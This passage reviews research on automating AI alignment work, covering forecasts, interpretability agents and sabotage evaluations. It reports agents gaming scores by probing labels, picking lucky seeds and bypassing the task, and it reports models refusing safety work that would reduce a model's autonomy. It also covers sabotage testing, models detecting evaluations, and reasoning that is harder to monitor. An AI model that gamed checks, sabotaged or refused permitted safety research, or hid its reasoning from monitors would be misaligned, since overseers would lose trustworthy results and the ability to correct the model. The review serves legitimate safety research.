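Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research well enough. He distinguishes work that aims to improve a number, ordinary science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He puts most interpretability research in ordinary science. Researchers can test its claims by experiment, and they can study AI models faster and with better access than they can study brains. People have a good record of judging such work, but a much weaker one in philosophy or futurism.

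He agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly in how much he expects this to slow progress. His immediate target is a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances they cannot test. Automated experiments could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the system's help.

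Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with completed research projects, so the two sides agree on what to try next. But success on questions with known answers may not carry over to a safety assessment. Carlsmith grants that such tests are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because researchers there agree less about what is correct.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), written for his colleagues on AISI's alignment team, Charlie Griffin argues that safe feedback is often indirect, while direct feedback can be dangerous. A doctor learns more from giving a new drug to a patient than from testing it in a petri dish, but the patient may die. Research on AI capabilities avoids this problem because even a vague research idea eventually affects benchmark scores or profits, and a failed attempt is usually survivable.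 Alignment researchers can't safely check their work by deploying a superintelligence, because it might turn out to be misaligned.

Griffin therefore thinks much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Pfau and Irving's held-out tasks give safe and exact feedback about prediction, but only indirect feedback about alignment. The sandbagging game gives more direct feedback about alignment, since it tests a method on behaviour that developers worry about.

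The choice of tasks and reward scale also matters because an error in either would affect everything the AI researcher produced. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct work to make particular systems more aligned. He expects AI to automate experiments fairly soon, but he groups the design of metrics and benchmarks with conceptual research because it has no reliable signal of progress. On this view, the people who write Pfau and Irving's 25 or so tasks and set the reward's scale are doing conceptual research, and automation begins once they have finished.

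Cotton-Barratt adds that developers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Optimising for the best available metrics could then give worse results than following their best guess about how to train the system. He still concludes that specifying good metrics now is more valuable because automated experiments may become plentiful.

### Resolution and the case for theory

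Pfau and Irving have since turned to a different kind of check. In June 2026, they and researchers from AISI and Timaeus launched Resolution, a nonprofit initially called Sequent. It aims to find principled reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that alignment observed under controlled conditions will hold elsewhere. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, with heavy use of AI.

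Its founders argue that theory makes more automation possible because it filters out false progress. A researcher builds a theory to explain some experiments, derives predictions and tests them in further experiments. A mistaken idea must therefore pass two kinds of check, so people can let AI systems explore more ideas in parallel. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof is either correct or not, so it can be rewarded without relying on a fallible judge. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) likewise claims that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing".

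Proof checking solves only part of the problem that led Pfau and Irving to leave corrigibility and power-seeking out of their 2025 forecast. A proof shows what follows from a definition of corrigibility, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by the word. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they plan to rely on experienced human researchers for that kind of judgement. They also expect their theories to be simplified enough that experiments could still add confidence to a formal proof. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they say they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved are not scheming.

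## What have experiments and the passage of time shown?

Pfau and Irving gave a 66% probability that AI would become able to develop new approaches to interpretability between 2027 and 2030. Their forecast uses time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Pfau and Irving guessed that developing a new interpretability paradigm would require a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that horizons would double every 100 to 250 days.

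METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which came out in the same month as the case study, put the best model's horizon at about one hour. Getting from there to 40 hours takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, doublings. Getting to 1,000 hours takes about 10. Combining the extreme assumptions gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every 250 days |
|---|---|---|
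| 40 hours | September 2026 | November 2028 |
| 1,000 hours | December 2027 | January 2032 |

Pfau and Irving were unsure how to convert a researcher's working time into a horizon. An interpretability paper may take months, but if much of the work consists of pieces that could be done in parallel, only the longest piece should count, and automation would come sooner.

Pfau and Irving's assumptions imply that the best time horizon in December 2026 should be between 6 and 75 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since overtaken. That implies a doubling about every 87 days, slightly faster than their fastest assumption. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, but even 6 hours would mean a doubling about every 130 days. By this measure, progress has been on the fast side of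 their forecast.

### Can AI agents improve interpretability methods?

A long time horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent can invent a new kind of method. In the closest test of this so far, *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. This task is very close to the kind Pfau and Irving had in mind, and scoring it requires no judge.

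Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models explained themselves. Some learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. This matters because a white-box tool can only add what the model's behaviour doesn't already reveal. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on its contribution:

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

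Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions already seen, and V is the model's own explanation. The quantity I measures how much information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. If the explanation already reveals the rule, this quantity is close to zero and no tool can help much.

The results fit this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them gave 81.8% accuracy, and no white-box tool did better. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points from a baseline of 75%. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. Most of them detected which facts were in the input rather than which ones the model used. So white-box methods can beat behavioural ones on tasks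 like these, as the case study requires, but today's do so by a small margin.

Zhong and colleagues then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the agent that used the tools. Claude Code tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for about $600, without human advice on methods. During development it saw scores only for car purchases. On those decisions, its best variant scored 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for the best existing tool, a gradient method called RelP. On the other kinds of decision, the variant scored 80.6% and RelP scored 79.2%. These differences are mostly within the margin of error, although the variant had a clearer advantage in identifying which facts a rule used.

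The improvement carried over to new scenarios, which a held-out score should encourage. But it came from using RelP more skilfully, for example by having a program generate candidate rules and giving the agent a more structured way to check them. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other attempts and found no new source of information about the models. The result is therefore a better way to use an old paradigm, while the forecast is about new ones. The search was also much weaker than the one Pfau and Irving describe, because nobody trained Claude Code on the results.

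Other researchers have tested a more basic skill, using an existing tool well. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or drug dosing. For each concept, the agent had to find the best match among the 131,072 features of a ready-made sparse autoencoder. It wrote test texts, saw which features responded and submitted one. Tan and colleagues compared its choice with a reference feature chosen by experts:

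| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept apart from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to the right texts, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model writes. They often misread their own measurements. An AI judge scored the changes in the model's writing, so the second result is less certain than the first. The agents' ranking correlated at 0.8 with their ranking on a general index of AI ability. This gives some support to a forecast that extrapolates from general capability, at least for routine interpretability work.

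### Are the scores good enough to optimise?

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI agent by checking whether it could reproduce human researchers' findings from six published circuit analyses. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. An AI judge then compared its explanations with the published ones.

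The agent looked competitive with the experts, but it did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. Claude could also recite at least one of the circuits from memory, down to the individual components. Its accuracy fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of the experimental results, so it wasn't relying only on memory. But a score that mixes recall with discovery doesn't measure how good the agent is at research.

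The published answers weren't always right either. One paper had described an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, as attending to the previous word or word fragment. Haklay and colleagues found that the head gave that position the most attention in only 42% of cases.

All this supports Pfau and Irving's decision to score methods by what they predict about a model's behaviour. Haklay and colleagues propose a similar check. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On this measure, the experts' groupings of heads did much better than random ones, and the AI systems' groupings usually fell in between. The check doesn't require a judge or a published answer, but it tests only whether heads belong together, not whether the description of their job is correct.

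Automatic scores can still be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing sparse autoencoders. Two failed badly. On some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each to see which metrics could tell them apart. Only seven of 34 metrics did so reliably, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. On several of the other 27, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs. A research agent that tried dozens of variants against such a metric would mostly select ones that scored well by chance.

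This only partly weakens the claim that people can already write suitable tasks. SAEBench has to use indirect measures because nobody knows what a language model's true features are. Pfau and Irving's tasks have correct answers, so a high score at least means that the predictions came true. Their scores could still be noisy. The most reliable evaluation in Chanin's audit used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version, and Chanin considers the larger number one of the two main reasons for its reliability. By comparison, 25 tasks split three ways look like too few to separate methods of similar quality.

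### Automated research on other alignment problems

AI agents have made more progress on alignment problems outside interpretability that also come with a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment at Anthropic on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

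PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. One of the agents' better methods, which scored 0.93, probed the strong model's activations for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. This may count as automated interpretability under Pfau and Irving's broad definition. But the researchers had given each agent a different starting idea, one of which was to use interpretability tools.

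The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some agents changed a single prediction and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. On coding problems they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. Wen and colleagues say that limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Pfau and Irving's pseudocode has the same leak, because the held-out scores feed back into the research agent.

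The best method also worked on new kinds of data, so some of the progress was real. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they set up the trial poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

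In a later, broader experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking. For each problem, the agents tried to improve small models' scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark failed to improve. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

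Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method won on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

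They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. A less obvious problem was that the score didn't count damage to the model's general abilities. Methods had to pass a check for this, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. On all ten problems, the winning methods lowered the models' measured ability to follow instructions, and on five the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

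In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on alignment audits, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is a more promising sign for real use than the Sonnet 4 trial, although AI systems ran and graded the audits.

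Of the ten problems, power-seeking is the most relevant to the case study, which gave it as an example of a field that lacks a metric. Chen and colleagues scored it partly with a 2023 benchmark of text adventures in which a model can gain power by harmful means, so a usable score existed two years before Pfau and Irving wrote. But Pfau and Irving were discussing how to turn the concept of power-seeking into an exact definition, which the agents didn't attempt. The agents took other people's benchmarks as given, and 95% of their methods for this problem used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

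The experiment therefore confirms that automating research depends on having a metric, but it also shows that more research can be automated than the case study suggested. Agents can start work with a rough measure of a vague concept. Improving on that measure doesn't show that they have solved the problem, since a model that behaves better in text adventures could still seek power in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

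### Sabotage and the limits of behavioural methods

These experiments mostly measure what agents can do when they try. An agent might instead sabotage safety research, especially research meant to control models like itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. It placed four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company and asked them to help with research that would change or monitor an AI model, in many cases the same model that was being tested. Each task gave the tested model chances to do the work badly on purpose.

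Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged some cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused openly to do the work, for example when it would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because people can see it, but it would still hinder a plan to have AI do most safety research.

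The models could sometimes tell that they were being tested, which weakens the result as evidence. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without prompting in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 17.1%. The models could barely distinguish simulated ordinary coding tasks from real use, but the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. All four models are also more than a year old.

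Better white-box methods could help with this problem because they don't depend on the model behaving naturally during a test. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard behavioural safety measures can't reliably handle a model that only pretends to be aligned. Pfau and Irving hoped that automated interpretability would arrive while behavioural methods were still good enough.

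There are signs that behavioural methods are getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to build and use monitors that read a model's activations directly.

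Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. Both teams have moved closer to Pfau and Irving's view that an interpretability method should be judged by how useful it is. But people still lead this work. If behavioural monitoring becomes unreliable before automated research produces something better, developers will have to depend on the white-box tools those teams have built by then.
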